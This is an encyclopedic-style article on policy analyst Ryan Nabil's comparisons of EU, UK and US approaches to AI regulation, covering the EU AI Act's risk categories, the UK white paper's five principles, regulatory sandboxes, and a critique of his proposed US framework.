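# Ryan Nabil on how the UK, the EU and the US regulate AI

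## Ryan Nabil's career and the three regulatory models he compares

Ryan Nabil is a technology-policy analyst who wrote about regulating artificial intelligence (AI) at two Washington think tanks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) and the National Taxpayers Union Foundation (NTUF). From 2021 on, he compared how governments deal with AI, mainly those of the EU, the UK and the US. The EU has passed a single statute, the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for each category. The British government published five principles in 2023 and left existing regulators to apply them. The US has no general AI statute and relies on existing agencies, presidential orders and a growing number of state laws.

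Nabil wrote mainly for American officials and advised them to learn from Britain. In *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance* (2025), he argued that the British model suits the United States better than the European one because the English and American legal systems are alike. In both, courts fill out general rules case by case. He also wrote at length about regulatory sandboxes, which are programmes in which firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with guidance or temporary waivers.

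### Career and employers

Nabil earned a bachelor's degree in economics at Kenyon College in Ohio and also studied at Oxford. He then spent three years at the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, working on the global economy, financial regulation and farm policy, according to his biography at the Competitive Enterprise Institute. He next earned a master's degree in global affairs at Yale, then held a Fox International Fellowship at Sciences Po in Paris, where he studied British and EU foreign policy. He speaks French and German, and his case against the EU Act draws on German trade associations and the Bavarian state government as well as the English-language press.

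He was a research fellow at CEI by August 2021. CEI was founded in 1984 and campaigns for less regulation in fields including energy, finance, labour and food. On its page *Our Mission*, the institute describes its aim as reforming "America's unaccountable regulatory state"; Ballotpedia, in *Competitive Enterprise Institute*, calls it libertarian. Much of Nabil's work there concerned broadband subsidies, data privacy and net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. He sent some of his work to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, before the UK government had settled its approach to AI.

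By June 2023 he was director of technology policy and senior fellow at NTUF, the think tank of the National Taxpayers Union (NTU). NTU calls itself the oldest taxpayer advocacy organisation in the US and, in a staff announcement, a "free-market organization". It lobbies Congress on taxes and spending and runs a technology centre. NTU described the centre's purpose as developing "light-touch" regulatory frameworks in an undated job advertisement, *Director of NTU's Center for Emerging Technologies*.

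According to his NTU biography, *Ryan Nabil*, Nabil also belonged to the working group on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, in the Heritage Foundation's 2025 presidential transition project. Better known as Project 2025, this was a conservative effort to prepare policies and staff for the next Republican administration. It is unclear what he contributed, and his membership alone doesn't show that he wrote anything the project published.

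Both employers want lighter regulation, which is relevant when weighing his work. But he did not always take the positions those affiliations would suggest. He asked Congress to put AI principles into statute and criticised a Republican senator's deregulatory AI bill.

The National Taxpayers Union (NTU) now lists him as a former director. His last dated text in its *Center for Emerging Technologies* listing is a letter of 5 March 2026 on the KIDS Act, a bill on children's safety online. Other people wrote all the newer texts there. No later post of his is known as of December 2026.

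### His main texts on AI

- **August 2021:** *The EU's Recently Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act Goes Too Far*, in The National Interest, an article warning that the draft EU law would burden small firms and drive entrepreneurs abroad.
- **August 2022:** *How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare*, a CEI study, mostly of sandboxes for financial technology.
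- **2022, exact date uncertain:** *Strategies to Improve the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, a CEI paper on federal research policy that also proposed a federal AI sandbox.
- **June 2023:** *Consultation Response to the Artificial Intelligence White Paper*, his answers to the British government's questions about its plan.
- **July 2023:** *Letter to the White House*, a proposal for an American framework on British lines.
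- **2024:** *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*, a long article in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Policy* comparing sandbox plans in Britain, the EU, Norway and Switzerland.
- **March 2025:** the comments already mentioned on a "flexible, innovation-focused" approach, which he sent to the White House while it was drafting its AI Action Plan.
- **October 2025:** *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes*, a brief on the SANDBOX Act, Senator Ted Cruz's bill to create a federal AI sandbox run from the White House.

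In 2021 he credited America's "hands-off approach" with producing more innovation than the EU's, and his only advice to Congress was to avoid copying the EU. But by July 2023 he wanted Congress to legislate AI principles, oversee how regulators applied them and make the agencies coordinate. The March 2025 comments repeat much of the 2023 letter, often word for word, but are addressed to the Trump administration instead of the Biden administration. His additions include a warning to Republicans not to assume that every AI rule is harmful or that having no rules is always progress.

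He kept writing on the subject after the October brief. His *Publications* list at the National Taxpayers Union includes a December 2025 post on the Trump administration's plan to override state AI laws and a January 2026 letter on the AI Action Plan.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member states, without each passing its own version. It also covers companies elsewhere that sell AI systems in the EU, which is one reason American analysts care about it.

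Nabil describes the Act as typical of civil-law countries, where legislators negotiate detailed rules in advance and leave less for courts and regulators to work out. In his 2023 letter to the White House, he wrongly said that the Act needed the consent of all 27 member states. It needed only a qualified majority of them, as he wrote in his 2025 comments. That meant at least 15 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Act also needed a majority in the European Parliament.

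The final Act keeps the risk categories from the Commission's draft, which the Library of Congress, in *European Union* (2021), summarised as a scale from unacceptable to minimal risk.

| Category | Example | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them badly in unrelated matters as a result | Ban |
| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants | Assessment against the Act's requirements before sale, then continuing controls |
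| Limited risk | A customer-service chatbot | Telling users that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | None specific to the category; codes of conduct are voluntary |

Nabil got the last row slightly wrong in the 2023 letter by writing that developers of minimal-risk systems must comply with a code of conduct. Two years earlier, the Library of Congress had described compliance at the low end of the risk scale as voluntary.

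The four labels are a simplification, as Nabil acknowledged. The legal text lists banned practices, defines high-risk systems and sets transparency duties, and "minimal risk" is whatever remains. The categories can overlap. A chatbot that interviews and grades job applicants is a high-risk system and must also disclose that it is a machine.

Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, and that an outside body has to check before sale. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the Act, in areas such as education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For example, a company that develops a tool for ranking job applicants has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical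 documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible. It then has to carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. For most of the listed purposes, the developer does this check itself. The employer who uses the tool has fewer duties, including putting a competent person in charge of overseeing it.

General-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, can serve many different tasks, so they fit badly into a scheme that sorts systems by use. The 2021 draft had no separate rules for them, but legislators added some during the negotiations. Developers must document these models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers of models with "systemic risk"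 must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. These rules apply regardless of how a model is used, which conflicts with Nabil's advice to regulate the applications of AI rather than the underlying technology.

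National authorities enforce most of the Act, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Each member state must also set up an AI sandbox or join one with other states. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes sandboxes as controlled environments for developing and testing systems before they reach the market.

### The UK white paper

A white paper is a British government's statement of what it intends to do. It has no legal force of its own. The one on AI, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, came out in March 2023 under a Conservative government. It created no new regulator and no list of high-risk uses. Instead it asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields:

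- **Safety, security and robustness:** a system should work reliably and withstand misuse.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to learn that AI is in use and, as far as the situation calls for it, how it reaches its results.
- **Fairness:** a system should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's legal rights.
- **Accountability and governance:** someone identifiable should answer for the system.
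- **Contestability and redress:** people whom a harmful decision affects should have a way to challenge it.

Nabil traces them to the guidelines for trustworthy AI of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries.

This approach is principles-based because the government states broad aims and regulators decide what they require in a particular case. It is also context-specific, because the rules depend on how and where someone uses a system. In Britain, unlike in the EU, no AI statute puts the job-applicant tool in a category. Equality law and data-protection law already apply to it, and the bodies that enforce those laws are supposed to read them with the five principles in mind. If the tool is harmful in one setting but not in another, they can treat the two differently without waiting for Parliament.

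Such a system can leave gaps, and two regulators can take conflicting approaches to the same product. The government therefore proposed a set of central functions, including a central risk function, a body outside the sectoral regulators that watches for new or cross-sector risks and advises on who should act. The government also expected to place a legal duty on regulators, after a trial period, to have due regard to the principles. Nabil strongly supported this duty in his response, dated 21 June 2023, the closing date for comments listed on the UK government's *AI regulation* page.

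The UK still has no AI statute, although the government that chose not to introduce one has left office. At the Labour Party conference in September 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in Andy Burnham's government, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese reported in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (2026). Ministers were under growing pressure at the time to legislate for the most advanced models.

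### The United States

American AI regulation comes from several sources. The first is the sectoral agencies, which apply laws that Congress mostly wrote before modern AI existed. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI in medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration deals with autonomous aircraft, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI does. In comments to the White House in October 2025, Nabil wrote that these agencies already have broad authority over AI in their fields. He endorsed the sectoral approach but complained that nobody coordinates it.

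Presidents can also quickly issue or revoke executive orders and instructions to agencies. President Biden signed a wide-ranging order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. Under Biden's order, the White House budget office drafted rules for the government's own use of AI, and Nabil commented on them in *NTUF Comments to OMB on AI Governance* (2023). The federal government also publishes voluntary guidance for companies, notably the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework.

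State and city laws cover some of what Congress has not regulated. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, so an employer using the applicant-ranking software must have it audited there but not in most other American cities. Federal law against job discrimination applies in both cases.

Congress has passed laws on parts of AI policy but no comprehensive statute. A 2020 act organised federal AI research, and a 2025 act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a single national framework, but Congress still had to write it, as the Taxpayers Protection Alliance noted in *Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI Framework* (2025). Congress does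 not appear to have done so by December 2026. Marwick wrote in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (2026) that in the November 2026 midterms, Michigan elected a senator who had called for a federal agency to regulate the most advanced models, and Manny Rutinel, a co-sponsor of the Colorado law, won a seat in the House of Representatives.

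## The EU AI Act and the UK white paper: fixed risk categories or regulators' judgement

Nabil first argued against the EU AI Act in August 2021, four months after the European Commission proposed it. In an article for The National Interest, he welcomed the planned bans on social scoring and some biometric surveillance. He objected to the duties on ordinary businesses, which he thought would affect too many firms and cost small ones too much.

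### The 2021 article

Nabil thought two of the draft's definitions were too broad, including its definition of AI, which listed techniques such as "statistical approaches" and Bayesian estimation, a standard way to update a probability with new data. A firm using fairly ordinary statistical software might therefore have been subject to an AI law. Legislators later dropped the list, and the final Act defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Nabil still called the definition "vague and overly broad" in 2025.

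He also criticised the high-risk category. He listed sectors in which AI could count as high-risk, including education, finance, health and IT, and noted that the listed sectors together produce 35 per cent of the EU's GDP. But that figure doesn't show how much of the software in a bank or a hospital the Act would regulate.

He cited an estimate that the law would cut AI investment in Europe by 20 per cent and cost the economy €31 billion over five years. He also wrote that a small or medium-sized firm with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000 to comply, and that this would reduce such firms' profits from these products by 40 per cent. He seems to have assumed a firm with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10 per cent, which would earn €1 million. If so, the 40 per cent figure applies only to a firm of that size that pays the maximum. At that margin, the same cost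 would wipe out the profit of a firm with a turnover of €3 million. He also confused the EU's definitions of small and medium-sized firms. Fifty employees and a turnover of €10 million are the limits for a small firm, while medium-sized firms can have up to 250 employees and a turnover of €50 million.

Nabil forecast a brain drain, with innovative businesses moving to places like London and Silicon Valley, but he named no company or founder that had left or planned to leave.

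### Unequal risks within a sector

By March 2025 the Act was law, and Nabil gave the White House two reasons not to copy it. The first was that it doesn't separate serious from minor risks within the same sector. He claimed that it treats every AI task in running critical infrastructure as high-risk. Using AI to optimise a nuclear plant's operations carries significant risk, he wrote, but using it to spot surface damage there usually carries much less.

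Nabil's claim is wrong. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI used in running digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, only when it is a "safety component". The 2021 draft already had this restriction for traffic and utilities. Nabil's footnote for the claim cites a law firm's 2021 article about the draft.

A system that looks for cosmetic scratches is not a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples based on draft guidelines, gives several similar cases. Robots that patrol heating plants and can only detect problems are not high-risk, and neither is software that checks photographs of newly installed electricity meters. The page also excludes a system that optimises an electricity grid by forecasting demand, because other systems handle the core safety functions. Nabil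 gives optimisation as an example of a serious risk, but it can fall outside the high-risk category.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, has drawn this line more clearly since July 2026. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or quality control don't count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Under this test, software that adjusts how a reactor runs would probably be high-risk and a scratch detector would not, which is the distinction Nabil wanted.

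The amendment also gives him some support. In the preamble to its official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), legislators accepted that the old definition of a safety component was unclear and risked extending the high-risk category "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". The Commission's classifications of example systems are also hard to predict. A real-time translation tool for public-transport staff is high-risk, but a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid is not, even though the Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability.

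Nabil's education example holds up better. In 2021 he named Duolingo's English test and quoted the draft Act, which listed tests "commonly required for admission to educational institutions". In 2025 he wrote more generally that online language tests, which are often cheaper than established ones like TOEFL and IELTS, would face the same compliance standards as medical diagnosis.

The final Annex III does not include the phrase about admission tests, but it does list systems that determine admission to educational institutions and systems that evaluate learning outcomes. A test that a company markets for university admissions could well be covered, while a practice test that people take for their own benefit probably isn't. If the test is high-risk, its developer has to meet the same basic requirements as the developer of a diagnostic system, but can assess its own product. When diagnostic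 software needs an outside check under medical-device law, that check also covers the AI requirements.

He also described employment and law as high-risk sectors, and warned about the effect on legal services. Annex III is narrower. In law, it covers AI that helps judges or other judicial authorities research and apply the law, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution such as arbitration, but not a program that reviews contracts for a law firm. In employment, it covers AI used for hiring, promotion, dismissal, monitoring workers and allocating tasks according to their behaviour or traits, so payroll software that does none of these things is not high-risk.

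Even a system on the list can escape the high-risk duties. Article 6(3), which legislators added after the 2021 draft and which Nabil did not mention, exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision, in the words that Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) quotes. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

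- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's judgement.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that only converts job applications into a common format could qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks the applicants could not. The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating things like a person's behaviour or performance at work from their data. The developer decides whether the exemption applies and has to document the reasons. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human reviewer or splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules is not enough to qualify.

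Nabil's objection still holds in a narrower form, because risks can vary a great deal within a single listed use. The Act applies the same rules to software that ranks applicants for a weekend job in a shop and software that ranks applicants to fly passenger jets, while a British regulator could require much less of the shop's software.

### A list that ages

Nabil's second objection was that lawmakers can't predict which uses of AI will be dangerous. He pointed out that chatbots had become widespread within two years, which few people could have foreseen five years earlier. He thought a fixed list would suit the United States especially badly, because Congress plans for technology less carefully than the EU and the UK do.

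The EU's list is easier to change than he suggested. The Commission can amend it by a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself, though the European Parliament or the member states can block it. The Commission can add a use that is at least as risky as those already on the list, or remove one that no longer poses a significant risk. But a new use has to fall within one of the eight areas that Annex III already names, such as education or law enforcement. Adding a ninth area would take new legislation. Congress could also write a list into statute and let an agency update it.

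The Act's history is better evidence for Nabil's view, because legislators twice failed to anticipate a problem. They had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and within two years they had to amend the final Act to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse images or sexual images of real people without their consent. They did respond both times, though, and the 2026 amendment took about eight months from proposal to adoption.

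Nabil's March 2025 comments don't mention the first of these examples, the rules for general-purpose models, although the final Act had been public for eight months. His table of risk categories comes from a 2022 summary and uses the draft's article numbers. It puts the transparency duties in Article 52 and the voluntary codes of conduct in Article 69, but they are in Articles 50 and 95 of the final Act. He did have the final text, since he cited it correctly on sandboxes. The omission matters because the rules for general-purpose models depend on what a model can do, while his two objections are about a list of uses.

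### The case for fixed categories

The main advantage of a list is that a company can check it before building anything. The European Commission stresses that the list is exhaustive and that a classification has the same effect in every member state. A firm that sells hiring software in Lisbon doesn't have to ask whether a regulator in Warsaw will judge the risk differently. Under the British approach, a firm may have to work out what several regulators expect, and those expectations can change.

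Fixed duties also protect people who can't easily protect themselves. A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked the applications, let alone be able to show that it was biased. The EU Act puts the burden on the developer before the product goes on sale, so protection doesn't depend on the applicant complaining or on a regulator making hiring software a priority.

So far the EU has given companies less certainty than this argument implies. The Commission's draft guidelines on Annex III run to almost 150 pages. Companies also need technical standards that explain how to meet the Act's general requirements, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.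 In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, legislators wrote that these delays and the slow creation of national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

### The EU Act since 2025

The EU responded with an amendment that postponed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
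|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also lets somewhat larger firms use the simpler paperwork available to small ones. It allows the Commission to relax some of the Act's requirements for products where other EU laws protect people equally well.

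Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes to the Act "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act overregulates, that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the EU has mostly given itself more time. Her view is close to Nabil's, but the narrower definition of a safety component is a real change on the point he raised.

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Enforcement of most of the rules already in effect began on 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

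As of December 2026, the rules that Nabil criticised most do not yet bind any company, so his predictions about their cost remain untested. The EU's strongest new powers concern general-purpose models, which he left out.

### Nabil's answers to the British consultation

Nabil had far fewer complaints about the British plan. In *Consultation Response to the UK Office for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he answered the government's consultation questionnaire, choosing "strongly agree" for most of the questions that offered a scale. He strongly agreed that the white paper's five principles would cover the risks of AI if regulators applied them well, that organisations should make clear when they are using AI, and that the plan struck the right balance between innovation and risk.

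Nabil also strongly supported the duty to have due regard to the principles, which would require regulators to consider them when making decisions without dictating the result. It would put no new duty on companies. He went further than the government was ready to legislate, suggesting that the principles themselves have a basis in statute so that regulators' approaches would not diverge too much. He also suggested that an existing or new body could have the power to review any contradictory guidance that regulators still issued.

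He asked for three changes or clarifications:

- **Innovation:** he wanted it added as a sixth principle and as a legal duty for regulators.
- **Explainability:** he wanted limits on any requirement to explain how a system reaches its results, so that it would not make useful systems less effective.
- **Redress:** he wanted people harmed by AI to rely on existing laws, updated where necessary, instead of a new legal route only for AI.

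An innovation duty would make regulators consider what people lose when a useful product is late or never arrives. Many British regulators have had a similar duty to consider economic growth since 2017. But an innovation duty doesn't settle how much innovation should count against safety or fairness. A regulator that wanted to restrict a biased hiring tool would have to decide how to weigh innovation against fairness, and the developer could cite the duty in arguing against the restriction.

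Nabil's answers on explainability are hard to reconcile. In one he gave encryption and medical diagnosis as areas where the requirement could do damage. In the next he asked for limits in "less sensitive AI applications", which hardly describes medical diagnosis, and in 2025 he himself used diagnosis as an example of a riskier use. Requiring explainability may mean giving up some accuracy, because the most accurate system may be one whose reasoning nobody can follow. A patient may prefer accuracy, but doctors need some way to notice when the system is wrong. The white paper asked only for "appropriate" explainability, so regulators could already decide this case by case.

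Nabil argued for using existing law because the same rules could then cover harm from any new technology. A job applicant who suffers discrimination has a claim under equality law whether a manager or a program made the decision. For this to work, the applicant has to know that a program was involved, so Nabil's support for disclosure is an important part of his position. He only "somewhat" agreed that the current routes to redress were adequate and that existing law would divide responsibility fairly among the companies that build, sell and use a system. He left blank the follow-up question on how to improve that division.

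Nabil expected regulators to rank the principles differently. Fairness, he wrote, matters much more when the police use AI than when a music-streaming service does. He found this kind of regulators' judgement lacking in the EU Act.

### Divergence after Brexit

Nabil had already encouraged Britain to move away from EU rules on net neutrality. In January 2023, in *Ofcom Consultation*, he responded to Ofcom's review of those rules for the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI). CEI's *How the UK Can Reform Net Neutrality Regulations and Promote Innovation* welcomed Ofcom's efforts to adopt a "more flexible, pragmatic" framework after Brexit. Britain had kept the EU's rules with minor amendments, and even after Ofcom revised its guidance, Bird & Bird's *Ofcom publishes updated guidance on net neutrality* described the two regimes as still "broadly consistent". Britain had more freedom on AI,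 because the EU Act came after Brexit and there was no inherited AI statute to change. British companies that sell AI systems in the EU still have to follow the Act there.

### Britain without an AI bill

The statutory duty that Nabil supported never became law. When Labour took office in July 2024, it announced that it would start designing a British AI law (Centre for European Reform, 2024). More than two years later, there is still no government bill.

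People who like the British approach also see problems with this. Brunel University London's *New study* presents the work of Asress Gikay, a legal academic who prefers regulation by sector to the EU's single law but thinks the current British framework falls short. In *Flexible or fragmented*, Leca argues that the flexible approach is becoming fragmented because it lacks a common basis in statute. Nabil's proposals for a legal duty and a body to resolve contradictions were meant to reduce this danger.

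Andy Burnham's government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had published the white paper, and the House of Lords questioned ministers about the decision in July 2026 (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). In September, more than 70 members of both houses asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

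On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), developers would have to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how they manage those risks. These proposals concern the companies that build the most advanced models, and the white paper's system of sectoral regulators is poorly suited to overseeing them, since a medicines or finance regulator has no particular responsibility for how a company trains a general-purpose model.

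Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass a cyber security bill covering essential services and data centres, but he did not announce an AI bill. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation at home.

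## A framework for the United States

### The 2022 paper on federal research

Before Nabil proposed a regulatory framework for the US, he suggested changes to the federal government's AI research strategy in a 2022 paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute. The government had published its National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan in 2016 and updated it in 2019, and Nabil's suggestions were for the next version.

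Nabil wanted the government to track which agencies, universities and branches of AI produced good results for the money they received, because he saw little sign that anyone was checking. He accepted that some projects take years to show results. But he proposed no measure of success, and the choice of measure would affect which recipients looked successful. Counting academic papers, for example, would favour universities over companies.

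He also wanted regular reviews of other countries' research programmes and AI rules, so that the US could copy their successes and avoid their mistakes. His examples included a French plan for a network of interdisciplinary institutes and British programmes for AI in insurance and legal services. He warned that foreign experience "might have limited applicability to the United States", a caveat that also applies to his later case for the British model.

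Many start-ups and universities can't afford to collect and clean the data they need to train AI. Nabil proposed publishing more non-sensitive federal data, such as climate records, in formats that suit AI research, but only data that the government already classed as low-risk and meant for the public. As an example of the cost problem, he said that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, took more than $25 million in hardware to train. Free data would not reduce that cost, because it is for computing.

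### Transparency and accuracy

The federal plan listed transparency among the aims of government-funded AI research. Nabil argued that transparency should rank above accuracy only in "limited, prespecified cases" such as criminal justice, law enforcement and human resources. He thought that in medical diagnosis and cybersecurity, detecting a disease or preventing an attack matters much more than explaining the algorithm.

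His exceptions are themselves a fixed list of sensitive uses, and they resemble some of the EU's high-risk areas. But his list would have guided only research and put no duties on companies.

Nabil's main example was Deep Patient, a program that researchers at New York's Mount Sinai Hospital trained on the medical data of 700,000 patients. According to Nabil, it reportedly predicted disease much better than comparable systems, but its engineers couldn't explain how it reached its predictions. If the government required explanations, doctors might have to stop using a program like this, and some patients would be diagnosed later or not at all.

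Unexplained predictions are hard to check. Suppose a program learns from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma rarely die. They survive because hospitals treat them more intensively, but the program might rate them as low-risk and recommend sending them home. A doctor who could see this pattern would recognise the mistake, but testing the program's accuracy on old records would not reveal it.

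Besides requiring explanations, hospitals can test a program on new patients and compare the results with doctors' decisions. Doctors have long prescribed some drugs without fully understanding how they work. But Nabil did not make his preference for accuracy conditional on such trials.

He also quoted a 2016 British government report, which pointed out that publishing a program's code doesn't prove that anyone used that code in a particular decision. This is a good argument against relying on published code but a weaker one against explanations, because a doctor usually wants to know which symptoms or test results led to a prediction, not to read the code.

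### The proposal of March 2025

Nabil first set out his regulatory framework in his July 2023 letter to the White House, *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Regulation*. In the March 2025 version, Nabil divided the work like this:

1. Congress writes AI principles into statute and gives regulators a legal duty to consider innovation. It also sets up oversight of the regulators and ways for them to coordinate. Together with the administration, it decides which risks to tolerate and which to regulate.
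2. Sectoral regulators apply the principles in their own fields. They write guidance and rules, and take action against companies that break them.
3. A central risk function watches for new risks. It advises Congress and the administration on whether to act and which regulator should do so, and gives the regulators technical help.
4. Businesses follow the rules and supply information. If their safeguards fail to deal with a risk, they tell the regulator and the central risk function.

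The reports from businesses are meant to keep the rules up to date. If a bank found that its lending software was treating some customers unfairly despite its safeguards, it would report this. The regulator could then change its rules, and the central risk function could check whether other industries had the same problem. If existing law was inadequate, Congress could amend it.

Nabil offered Britain's five principles as an example but did not draft American ones. He wanted the central risk function to include scientists, officials and independent people from the private sector. He did not say who would appoint them or whether they could force a company to hand over information, only that businesses would provide it "as necessary and appropriate".

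### An AI investment adviser

Nabil recognised that several regulators might claim authority over the same product. For example, an AI investment adviser that handles customers' personal data could fall under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and state regulators.

Overlap is a real problem, but this list is odd. It leaves out the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main federal regulator of investment advisers. It includes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits and so would normally be involved only if a bank offered the product.

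Suppose the product studies customers' spending and recommends funds to them. The SEC might want the company to keep detailed records so inspectors can check whether the advice suited each customer. The FTC might want it to delete personal data it no longer needs. Under Nabil's plan, central staff would look for conflicts like this and give the agencies a forum to discuss them and issue joint guidance. The agencies could agree, for instance, that the company must keep the records for a fixed period and then delete them.

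If the agencies could not agree, the central risk function could only make a recommendation, which would not change the laws that each agency enforces. Nabil had suggested a stronger arrangement to the British government, with a body that could review contradictory guidance. For the United States, he asked Congress to create "oversight over regulators", but didn't say who would provide it or whether they could overrule an agency.

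### Republicans and the patchwork of state laws

In March 2025, Nabil warned Republicans against seeing every AI rule as bad, which he called "binary thinking". He argued that if Congress did nothing, the states would pass their own laws and companies would face different requirements from state to state. Republicans who opposed all federal rules could therefore end up with more regulation.

In his October comments to the White House, Nabil described American regulation as "at once burdensome and inadequate", with growing paperwork but gaps in areas such as data privacy.

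Nabil's framework would not remove the patchwork by itself. Federal law overrides state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict, and broad principles for federal agencies would conflict with few state laws. New York City, for example, could still require audits of hiring software. To stop this, Congress would have to expressly override state and local AI laws, which Nabil did not ask for in either set of comments.

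### Would the British model work in America?

Nabil prefers the British model mainly because English and American courts are similar. They are, but the British approach also depends on Parliament. A British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so it can change the law fairly quickly if a regulator lacks a power it needs. An American president often can't count on Congress to do the same.

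American judges also leave regulators less room to interpret broad principles than Nabil's plan seems to assume. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in June 2024, the Supreme Court ended the courts' 40-year-old practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If Congress simply required AI to be "fair", judges could reject an agency's view of what that meant. Congress could reduce this risk by clearly giving agencies the power to decide what such terms mean, but the British principles alone would not do that. Nabil did not discuss the ruling in his March 2025 comments.

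Nabil's criticism of guidance is another difficulty. Guidance is a large part of the British approach because regulators can revise it quickly. But in October 2025 he complained that American agencies rely on it too much. He wrote that it isn't legally binding and that agencies can change or withdraw it without due process, which makes it hard for companies to plan. He wanted agencies to make formal rules where companies need lasting standards. To do that, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and be ready to defend the final rule in court. This can take years, so an American version would lose some of the flexibility that attracted him to the British model.

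Nabil acknowledged that his proposals needed adapting to American institutions. A stronger argument for the British model is that American agencies already regulate AI by sector. The Food and Drug Administration knows more about medical devices than a new AI agency would, so Congress would not have to build that expertise from scratch.

### Regulating uses or models

Nabil also argued that the risks of AI depend on how people use it, not on the technology itself. He contrasted AI with atomic energy and space technology, which far fewer industries use. A chatbot that answers shoppers' questions usually poses less risk than a system that helps diagnose cancer, even if both run on the same model. For risks like these, it makes sense to regulate how people use AI.

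Other risks arise before anyone has chosen a use. A model that can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons is dangerous as soon as someone steals it, whatever its developer intended. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, show that Britain's focus on uses left the development of the most advanced models without binding rules. They want a flexible, principles-based regulator for this work. So a government could accept Nabil's case for principles and still regulate models directly.

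Training the most advanced models takes enormous computing power, so such a regulator could focus on a handful of companies and leave most AI firms alone. Critics worry that this would concentrate power and distract from more immediate harms. Deciding which models to cover is also hard, because better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing power.

British ministers had begun to doubt that regulating how AI is used would be enough. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the Conservative government said in February 2024 that it expected every country to eventually want binding requirements for highly capable general-purpose systems, although it did not introduce any. Nabil still relied on the 2023 white paper in his comments a year later.

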